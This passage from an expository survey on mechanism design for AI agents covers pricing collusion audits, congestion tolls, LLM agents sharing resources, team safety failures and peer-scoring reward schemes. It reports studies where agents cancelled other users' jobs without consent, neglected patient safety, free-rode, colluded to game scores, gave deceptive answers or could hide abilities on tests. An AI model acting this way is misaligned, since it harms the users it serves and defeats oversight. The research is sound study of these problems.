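| A third seller with random prices near 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The agents did not know about the charge and saw only that high prices earned them less. With the profit wording, the charge still worked better than the warning, and it reduced the gap between the two wordings. The third seller lowered prices most, partly because any new competitor takes customers. With that seller in the market, the competitive price was about 1.38, so the agents were charging less than was best for them.

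Limiting what sellers know about each other is another option, and Keppo and colleagues' results give it some support. But Bichler and colleagues found that conventional learning algorithms reached competitive prices much sooner when they could use the rival's price. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that a broad ban on information exchange could prohibit the algorithms that find competitive outcomes.

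### Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can decide which sellers its customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices.

In an extreme version, the platform in our example shows only the cheaper product and picks at random if the prices are equal. Two sellers that both charge 1.92 earn 26.6 each on average. If one cuts its price to 1.80, it gets all the exposure and earns 55.2. Undercutting more than doubles its profit, compared with a gain of only 22 percent without steering.

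A patient seller may still keep its price high if its rival can retaliate in the next period. Even if retaliation drives profits to zero, the discount factor needed to sustain a price of 1.92 only rises from 0.39 to about 0.52. But if the platform lets the first seller to cut its price keep all the exposure for as long as it holds the new price, the rival can no longer punish it, and cutting is profitable however patient the sellers are.

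Johnson and colleagues find that, in theory, steering can greatly benefit buyers even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, however, these benefits could require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns serving the market and sharing the profits. In an earlier version of the paper, Rhodes, Johnson and Wildenbeest (2020) found that steering could also raise the platform's own profits, depending on how the platform earns revenue. The simulations did not include language-model sellers, which might find other ways to share the market.

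When products differ, steering also keeps some customers from the product they prefer. If the platform in our example shows only one product, efficiency is therefore at most 85 percent, even when the price equals cost. That is no better than monopoly pricing with both products shown, though buyers gain about 100 instead of 33. Whether to steer this strongly depends on whether the designer cares about buyers or total value.

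### Auditing for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller separately. Their test uses *calibrated regret*, which is stricter than the regret defined in the section on bidding agents. For each price a seller has charged, the test measures how much more the seller would have earned by charging one other price on all those occasions, with rivals' prices held fixed. Ordinary regret is too weak for this test because agents without it can still keep prices far from the competitive level, as the earlier first-price auction example showed. Bichler and colleagues note that when sellers of identical products have no calibrated regret, their profits can't exceed the gap between one allowed price and the next.

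The audit can be done without establishing why prices are high. If two sellers hold the price at 1.92 by threatening each other, each could have earned 41.2 instead of 33.8 by charging 1.66, had its rival's prices stayed the same. Each therefore has regret of 7.4 per period, whether or not anyone can find the threat. The seller that commits to 1.64 has regret of about 1.7, while its rival has none because it always responds with its most profitable price. A seller whose algorithm has simply learned badly would also have regret.

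The regulator sets a limit on regret. With high probability, the test passes sellers whose true regret is below the limit and fails those whose *plausible* regret is at least twice the limit. Plausible regret is the lowest regret consistent with what the regulator knows about the seller's costs. Sellers with low regret can make their algorithms auditable with a small loss of profit. The first version of the test required algorithms to give every price some chance of being chosen, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement.

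The audit's main weakness is that its result depends on the sellers' costs. If two sellers each have a cost of 1 and charge 1.80, each has a regret of about 3.7 per period. But if their cost were 1.38, 1.80 would be the competitive price and their regret would be zero, so a regulator that can't rule out a cost of 1.38 has to pass them. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that this happened in a simulation with Q-learning sellers. The audit also needs a record of the probabilities behind each price, which a language model doesn't produce when it outputs only a single price, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

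## Roads, fisheries and other shared resources

In a *congestion game*, agents choose among shared resources such as roads, servers or charging points, and how well a resource serves its users depends only on how many agents use it. In this large class of games, self-interested agents must reach an equilibrium if they adjust one at a time, whereas competing bidders and sellers may never settle on one. The designer's main concern is therefore whether the equilibrium is a good outcome.

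### Why the improvements must end

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Write cᵣ(k) for what resource r costs each user when it has k users, and nᵣ for its current number of users. His proof uses the function

Φ = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

When an agent moves from road r to road s, its cost changes from cᵣ(nᵣ) to cₛ(nₛ + 1). The move removes the first term from Φ and adds the second, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the agent's cost. Every move that lowers the agent's own cost therefore lowers Φ. With finitely many agents and routes, there are finitely many combinations of choices, and none can recur while Φ keeps falling. These moves must therefore end, and when no agent can lower its cost by moving alone, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium.

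In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called any game with a function like Φ a *potential game*. The limits on learning described in the section on bidding agents still hold, because they concern learning rules that would have to work in every game.

Suppose 18 drivers choose between two routes, and each driver's cost is 210 plus 10 for every driver on their route, including themselves. If 13 start on the first route, a driver who switches cuts their cost from 340 to 270. After four drivers switch one at a time, each route has nine drivers, everyone's cost is 300, and nobody wants to switch. But if all the drivers respond simultaneously to the last split, the 13 switch together and all 18 end up on the second route. From then on, all 18 switch every time, and each has a cost of 390.

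The proof also requires each agent's ranking to be consistent. The process still ends if a ranking has gaps, but it may not end if a ranking has cycles. An agent that prefers route a to b, b to c and c to a can keep switching forever, even if no other agent changes routes.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of a bad equilibrium in 1920. One road always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it, and the average time is 1. If a share x used it, the average would be

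(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The *price of anarchy* for a road network is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. Here it is 4/3, the highest value possible in any network where each driver is a tiny part of the traffic and delays rise linearly with traffic. The 50 percent guarantee for autobidders is the same kind of bound, stated as a share of the best outcome.

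Drivers overuse the second road because they ignore the delay they cause others. One more driver slows all x of the others on that road, so the designer charges a toll of x, counting an hour of delay as equal to a unit of money. Travel time plus toll is now 2x on the second road and 1 on the first, so drivers split equally between the two. The average travel time falls to 3/4 of an hour. Travel time plus toll is still 1 for each driver, so drivers gain only if the designer returns the revenue to them.

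### When agents weigh money differently

An owner may tell an agent to get them there quickly without spending too much, but not say how many dollars an hour is worth. Suppose the agents weigh money at half the rate the designer assumed. They then treat the second road as if it took x + x/2, which equals 1 when x is 2/3, so the average time is 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9.

The agents still settle. If they give money a weight of w, the potential (with integrals in place of sums, since there are many small drivers) is

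Φ = (1 − x) + (1 + w)x²/2,

and its lowest point is x = 1/(1 + w). The mistaken weight moves the equilibrium but leaves the argument for convergence intact. A designer who saw traffic settle down could easily conclude that the toll was right.

The damage depends on the kind of toll. This table compares the toll of x with a fixed toll of 1/2. The two work equally well if the designer has the right weight.

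| Agents' weight on money | Toll of x: share on second road | Toll of x: average time | Fixed toll: share on second road | Fixed toll: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half what the designer assumed | 2/3 | 0.78 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| As assumed | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Twice what the designer assumed | 1/3 | 0.78 | 0 | 1.00 |

*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) reviews research showing that no fixed tolls can guarantee the best routing if the designer is unsure of the network, the amount of traffic or the drivers' sensitivity to money. Fixed tolls can even make traffic worse. For example, if half the drivers in the last row of the table stayed at home, the rest would take the second road without a toll and arrive in half an hour, but with the fixed toll they would all take the first road and need an hour.

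A designer who knows only a range for the weight can still choose a sensible toll. For parallel roads that have linear delays and all carry traffic, *Carrots or Sticks?* (2019) shows that the best scaling is to divide the toll by the square root of the product of the lowest and highest possible weights. If the weight could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, the toll becomes about 1.41x, and the average time is at most 0.757.

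Very large tolls can do even better. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) shows that tolls can remove the harm from differing sensitivities if there is no limit on their size, while subsidies can't. Suppose the designer charges 10 on the first road and 20x on the second. Agents that give tolls half the assumed weight compare 1 + 5 with x + 10x, so x is 6/11 and the average time is 0.752. The tolls matter so much more than the travel time that the agents' weight hardly affects their choice. This works only if drivers have to travel, because otherwise many would stay at home rather than pay such a toll.

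When agents differ, a fixed toll preserves the potential because it adds to each agent's cost an amount that doesn't depend on what the others do. A toll that varies with traffic may not preserve it exactly, but *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that in games close to a potential game, common ways for agents to adjust their choices still lead to approximate equilibria.

### Eighteen language models choosing routes

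Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents play the two-route game above for 40 rounds, choosing simultaneously in each round. The researchers varied whether each agent saw the past as a full chat transcript or a summary, whether it saw its payoffs or its regrets, and whether it saw everyone's choices or only its own.

When agents saw a summary, an average of about 40 percent took the emptier route, close to the equilibrium's 50 percent. When they saw the full transcript, the average was closer to 15 percent. With 3 drivers on one route and 15 on the other, the average cost per driver is 340, compared with 300 for an even split. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' explanations and found that those with transcripts often reacted only to the latest round, which is how drivers come to switch routes together.

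A second version added a free link between the two routes. Each route has one stretch that costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it and another that costs a fixed 210. The link lets a driver use both of the cheaper stretches, which cost at most 180 each, so taking it is a dominant strategy. When all 18 drivers take the link, each pays 360, which is 60 more than before it existed, an effect known as *Braess's paradox*.

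| Players | Average number taking the link, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript with payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Multiplicative weights algorithm | 13.9 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o, summary with regrets and own choices only | 17.7 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

In this version, the summaries generally lowered the agents' payoffs by leading them to a worse equilibrium. A designer should therefore check that the equilibrium is good before helping agents find it.

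A toll can also adjust automatically. In *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025), a toll on a similar link rises while drivers use it and slowly decays otherwise. Without the toll, half the drivers use the link and the average travel cost is 8.5. With it, almost all of them avoid the link and the average falls close to 8, and their choices provably converge. If drivers cared half as much about money, the toll would climb further, so the designer wouldn't need to know exactly how much they care about it.

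### Identical agents that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and see the same information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine Claude Haiku agents each sent a job to one of two resources. The first could complete six jobs and the second two. In all 24 runs of one version of the experiment, all nine agents chose the first resource after learning that it was working again, so they completed only six jobs per run and left the second resource idle.

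This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched would be certain to finish its job instead of having a two-in-three chance. If the agents had randomised with the best common probability, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Assigning the agents by number would have let them complete all eight.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested whether variety and learning help agents share a limited resource. In each round, seven agents decided whether to request a resource with room for C of them. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The agents used small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to predict the next round's demand from past demand. In the more sophisticated populations, the agents ran on different models, learned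 whether to follow their predictions, and could form groups with similar agents.

The sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half the agents, but when it had less room, they overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. With room for one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. The simplest agents each requested it at random with probability C/7, where C is the number of agents it had room for, which gives an overload rate of about 26 percent when C is 1.

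The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated agents, because the random rule has the right average demand built in, while the other agents had to find it. Overload is also only one kind of failure. When there is room for only one agent, the random agents leave the resource unused 34 percent of the time. The language models only predicted numbers, and a fixed formula turned these into decisions, so the result may not apply to agents that reason about each other. Johnson cites a separate experiment with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which larger models also did worse.

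### Fishing from a common stock

A congested road recovers once the traffic clears, but a depleted fishery can take years to recover or never do so. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of language models in this setting. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

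The agents can catch 10 tons each a month forever. If they each try to catch 12, they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

The instructions did not suggest that agents should be greedy or cooperative. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, GPT-4o made the resource last the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, while most of the other models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. Asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also made the resource last significantly longer.

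One owner's instructions could undo much of this cooperation. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told the newcomer to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch per agent almost halved. The other agents sometimes persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Selfish prompts may spread less easily in small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who choose between selfish and collective prompts, and the more successful prompts spread. In groups of 64, the selfish prompts took over in every game and led to poor outcomes. In groups of four, the collective prompts remained common in the shared-resource and public goods games, probably because some groups consisted entirely of cooperative agents and did very well.

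### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning in a single round of a public goods game between four players. As in *CoopEval*, each contributed point returned only half a point to its contributor. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
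|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways other than reasoning, but GPT-4o's own cooperation rate dropped to 33 percent when the researchers made it reason in 15 steps. Claude's results show that reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

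Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four agents using o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. An agent's owner could gain by switching to o1, but if all the owners switched, they would all earn less.

Free-riding is the dominant strategy in a single round of this game, so the reasoning models were mostly playing it better. The same ability helped the designer in second-price auctions, where stronger models bid more truthfully. Better reasoning tends to move agents towards the equilibrium, which helps the designer only if the equilibrium is the intended outcome.

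The ability to punish free-riders did not always help. In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The reasoning model o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 percent of its decisions, while the four models without reasoning never gave so little. On its high reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed over half its tokens but earned only 37 a round, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishing took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, which can explain the loss, though the researchers could afford only one run of this version.

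These prompts gave the agents no goal, by design. In *CoopEval*, where the prompt set the goal of maximising their own points, nearly all models defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Reasoning may therefore matter most when the owner leaves the goal unspecified.

### One agent per person, or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested more realistic shared resources. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for using AI models that was too small to run all their overnight jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their code tested and merged before a release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. Either a single agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages.

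| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight jobs, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

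Self-interest would predict some of this gap. The overnight score is the total value of everyone's jobs, but no researcher asked their agent to maximize that total. An agent that gives up its budget to a stranger's more urgent job raises the total but lets its own user down. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving other users' jobs alone may have lowered the total.

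But the teams also lost value in ways that helped nobody, such as spending the shared budget on jobs that never finished. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent with 4 agents to 10 percent with 16. In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. For 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5 failed to book in time, at least one agent eventually had all the facts.

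A rule change fixed part of the group-order problem. Other agents had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran the failed cases. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the new rule. This fits the conclusion of *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) that new rules help most when they repair how a group gathers and uses shared information.

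In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95 percent when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. For the overnight jobs, the researchers added a team lead with no jobs of its own. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of budget beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. That comparison favours the lead, because the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

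### Teams with a shared goal

Agents can neglect a common interest even when their interests don't conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained to behave well can still act badly as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude agents that all worked for the same user.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to select at least 27 of them for treatment. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which one to sacrifice.

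A manager and eight coders running on Claude Mythos Preview had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's safety on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its safety on another.

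The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Coders kept to their own parts of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account for 84 percent of the difference. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. The link was also weaker in the news task, where it was consistent for only one model.

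Payments can't solve this problem because the agents have no conflicting interests to correct. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements first and for one coder to be responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

A lead helped both the coding teams and the researchers with overnight jobs, but appointing one is easier in a coding team, where a firm that owns all the agents can give one of them authority over the rest. Separate owners have to agree on a lead, and a lead that ranks jobs by value has to rely on what the owners tell it. In the overnight tests, the users' requests reflected the real importance of their jobs. Real users would have a reason to exaggerate, and VCG payments are one way to remove that reason.

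## Reward schemes for agents whose preferences are unknown

VCG payments remove the reason to exaggerate only if the designer is right that each agent wants value for its own user and dislikes paying. The designer may not know what an AI agent wants or even what it can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (September 2026), Bergemann and colleagues propose two reward schemes for this situation. One scores each agent's report against the other agents' reports, and the other bases each agent's reward on how far apart the agents' actions are.

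### Agents that report and then act

In one model, an agent's type covers its preferences, the actions it can take, and its beliefs about the world and the other agents. The agents report their types, the mechanism sends each one a private instruction, and then they act. Each agent gets its own payoff from the outcome plus a reward that may depend on everyone's reports and actions.

A bidder in an auction can manipulate the outcome only by lying, because the auctioneer hands out the item. These agents can also disobey, or lie and then disobey, so the rewards must ensure that no agent gains from any of the three. An agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but can't fake one it lacks, which helps the designer. A version of the revelation principle still holds, so the designer needs to consider only rules under which the agents report honestly and obey.

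Bergemann and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the designer nothing and have no upper or lower limit. These assumptions are more plausible for AI than for people, because a developer can double the numerical rewards used to train a model without paying anybody, whereas an auctioneer who promises money has to pay it.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer scoring works when an agent can infer something about the other agents' types from its own. Each of an agent's possible types must come with different beliefs about the others' types, and the designer must know which beliefs go with which type.

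Write βᵢ[t](t₋ᵢ) for the probability that agent i, when its type is t, gives to the others having types t₋ᵢ. Write ‖βᵢ[t]‖² for the sum of the squares of these probabilities. If agent i reports t̂ᵢ, the others report t̂₋ᵢ and everyone obeys, agent i's reward is

rᵢ = Λ × [2βᵢ[t̂ᵢ](t̂₋ᵢ) − ‖βᵢ[t̂ᵢ]‖²] − uᵢ[t̂ᵢ](a, θ).

Here Λ is a positive number the designer chooses, and the last term is the payoff an agent of the reported type would get from the actions a in state θ. If the actions differ from the ones the mechanism prescribes, the reward is minus infinity, so no agent disobeys.

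The part in square brackets is a *quadratic score*. Suppose the agent's true beliefs are p and it reports a type with beliefs q. Its expected score is 2p·q − q·q, which equals p·p − ‖p − q‖². The expected score is therefore p·p if the agent reports truthfully, and misreporting lowers it by the squared distance between p and q.

An honest agent's own payoff cancels out, which leaves only the score. If the agent lies, the mechanism subtracts the wrong payoff, which gains the agent at most M, the largest difference between two types' payoffs. If d is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs, a lie's net gain is at most M − Λd, so honesty is optimal whenever Λ is at least M/d. The designer can then obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of, whatever their preferences.

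### An example with two types

Suppose the state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one of them, chosen uniformly at random, has type L. The designer wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. Without rewards, both choose 1, which matches the state half the time.

The mechanism tells both agents to choose 1 if they both report H, and 0 otherwise. An agent of type H thinks the other has type H with probability 2/3, while an agent of type L is certain that the other has type H. These beliefs give the following scores.

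| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, type H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from lying. Type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 for both types, and the designer gets the right actions every time. Because both types want the same thing, the mechanism subtracts the right payoff even after a lie, so any positive Λ works here.

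### Other equilibria, collusion and wrong beliefs

The same table contains equilibria that are useless to the designer. Suppose the first agent reports H and the second reports L, whatever their types. Neither gains by switching, since the first agent's score would fall from 1/9 to −1 and the second's from 1 to 7/9. But both agents then always choose 0, which is right only half the time. The second agent also prefers this equilibrium, because it scores 1, while an honest agent averages 2/3.

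In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6. Each then earns 2/3 on average, the same as under honest reporting. Peer scoring therefore achieves partial but not full implementation, and agents that can choose between equilibria have no common reason to choose the honest one. Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation to future work.

Agents that collude can do better still. If both always report H, each earns 7/9. Either could earn 1 by switching to L, so this isn't an equilibrium. But two copies of the same model that reason identically may never consider switching alone.

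The scheme also depends on the designer knowing the agents' beliefs. Suppose an agent of type H assigns probability p to the other being type H. Reporting H earns (1 + 6p)/9 and reporting L earns 2p − 1, so honesty is better only if p is below 5/6. The designer assumed p = 2/3, which leaves some room for error. But at p = 0.9 the agent lies, and a larger Λ makes the lie more attractive. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that present AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another, in which case the designer would have no stable beliefs to score.

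Finally, two types may have the same beliefs about the other agents but different preferences. For example, training may have given one of two models a stronger preference for action 1. The distance d between their beliefs is zero, so no value of Λ can separate them. This is a serious gap for agents with partly specified objectives, because an extra sentence in a prompt can change an agent's preferences without changing its beliefs about others.

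### Crémer and McLean's bets

The idea of using one participant's information to check another comes from auction theory. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) gives conditions under which a seller can earn as much, on average, as if the bidders' values were public. The method uses lotteries whose value to a bidder depends on that bidder's type.

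Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 or 4 with equal probability, and their values match two thirds of the time. In a second-price auction, a bidder with the high value gains 6 when the rival's value is low. This happens one time in three, so the average gain is 2. A bidder with the low value never gains.

The seller can add an entry fee that depends only on the rival's bid. Each bidder pays 4 if the rival bids 10 and receives 2 if the rival bids 4. A high-value bidder expects to pay 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 2 = 2, which takes away the whole gain. A low-value bidder expects to pay 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0. No bidder can affect their own fee, so honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The seller's average revenue rises from 6 to 8, which is the item's full average value to the winner.

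The bets must grow as the bidders' information about each other gets weaker. If the item is worth at most 10 and the bidders' values match only 51 percent of the time, a bidder must pay about 75 when the rival bids 10 and receive about 72 when the rival bids 4. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions*, a 2003 Columbia report, cites an earlier finding that the method fails if bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount.

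Small mistakes about beliefs also matter. Suppose the true figure is two thirds but a high-value bidder believes it is 70 percent. This bidder expects to gain 1.8 in the auction and pay 2.2 in fees, so it stays away.

Bergemann and colleagues present peer scoring as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. In training, rewards are free and unlimited, so the objection to large bets doesn't apply. It still applies to a marketplace that has to pay other people's agents in money, and an owner may not let an agent accept a bet of 75 on an item worth 10.

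### Peer prediction

Crémer and McLean's seller wants revenue, whereas a website that collects reviews only needs reviewers to be honest, even when nobody can check whether a review is correct. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised a scoring system for this problem called *peer prediction*. The system uses each rater's report to predict another rater's report, and the first rater's payment depends on how accurate the prediction was. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium under this scheme.

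The system needs information about how the raters' impressions are related. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, collected this information from the respondents themselves. They answer a question and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. An honest respondent therefore has no reason to move towards the majority view.

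Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replaced the known beliefs with a language model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates how probable one agent's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent scores

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

An answer from the second agent that raises the probability from 1 to 4 percent scores log 4, or about 1.4. An answer that gives the expert no information scores zero.

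Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that if all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium under this score and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. This improves on the scheme in the table above, where the agent that always reports L gets a higher reward than an honest one. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if there are many agents and experts and their beliefs are drawn from the same population. With four possible answers and two measures of variation in beliefs that add up to 1, their proof requires about 720 agents and as many experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95 percent probability, though fewer may be enough.

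### Training a model on peer scores

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training used no correct answers. Training on peer scores also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

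A weak expert may do well here because it can't work out the answer alone. It has to rely on what the agents write, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. A strong expert learns less from either. When the researchers compared scores with correctness, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they found these correlations:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Direct judging |
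|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer scores. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

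The theorems cover an agent that lies alone. In one test of collusion, the researchers told one, two or three of four agents to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest agents, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, switching from honesty to deception would on average have lowered an agent's score, even when most of the others were deceptive.

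These results show that the score can track truthfulness, but not that agents choose honesty because the score rewards it. The researchers picked the training pairs, and the models didn't need to understand the rules. The experiments also tested answers to factual questions, while Bergemann and colleagues want agents to reveal preferences and abilities. A model's report of its own preferences has no answer key, so a designer couldn't choose the expert in the same way.

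### Rewards that depend on disagreement

The second construction doesn't require the agents to report anything. Two agents see the state θ. The designer doesn't see it but wants both agents to choose actions equal to it. Agent i has a bias bᵢ and loses (aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)² when it takes action aᵢ, so on its own it would choose θ + bᵢ. The designer doesn't know either bias, but everyone knows the curve that links them, b₂ = f(b₁). The curve slopes downwards through the origin, so the biases have opposite signs unless both are zero.

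Take the curve b₂ = −2b₁ as an example. Write D for the gap a₂ − a₁ and η for a small positive number that the designer chooses. For this curve, the general formula in Bergemann and colleagues reduces to

r₁ = D²/2 − D²/(3η) and r₂ = D²/2 − 2D²/(3η).

For small η, both rewards are penalties for disagreement, and the agent with twice the bias faces about twice the penalty. Setting the derivative of each agent's total payoff to zero gives

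a₁ − θ = b₁ + D/(3η) − D/2

a₂ − θ = b₂ − 2D/(3η) + D/2.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = η(b₂ − b₁). The gap between the actions therefore reveals the difference between the biases, and with the curve this is enough to identify both. Since b₂ − b₁ = −3b₁, the term D/(3η) equals −b₁ and cancels agent 1's bias. The corresponding term cancels agent 2's bias. What remains is

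a₁ = θ − D/2 and a₂ = θ + D/2.

Each agent's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, so the agent has a single best reply. The two equations have a single solution, which is the only Nash equilibrium, so the scheme avoids the problem of bad equilibria that affects peer scoring. The designer's loss, the sum of the two squared errors, is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2.

Suppose that θ is 10 and the biases are −1 and 2.

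| Rewards | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| η = 0.5 | 9.25 | 10.75 | 1.125 |
| η = 0.1 | 9.85 | 10.15 | 0.045 |
| η = 0.01 | 9.985 | 10.015 | 0.00045 |

An equal penalty for both agents would not achieve this. As the penalty grew, the agents would come to agree on 10.5, halfway between their preferred actions.

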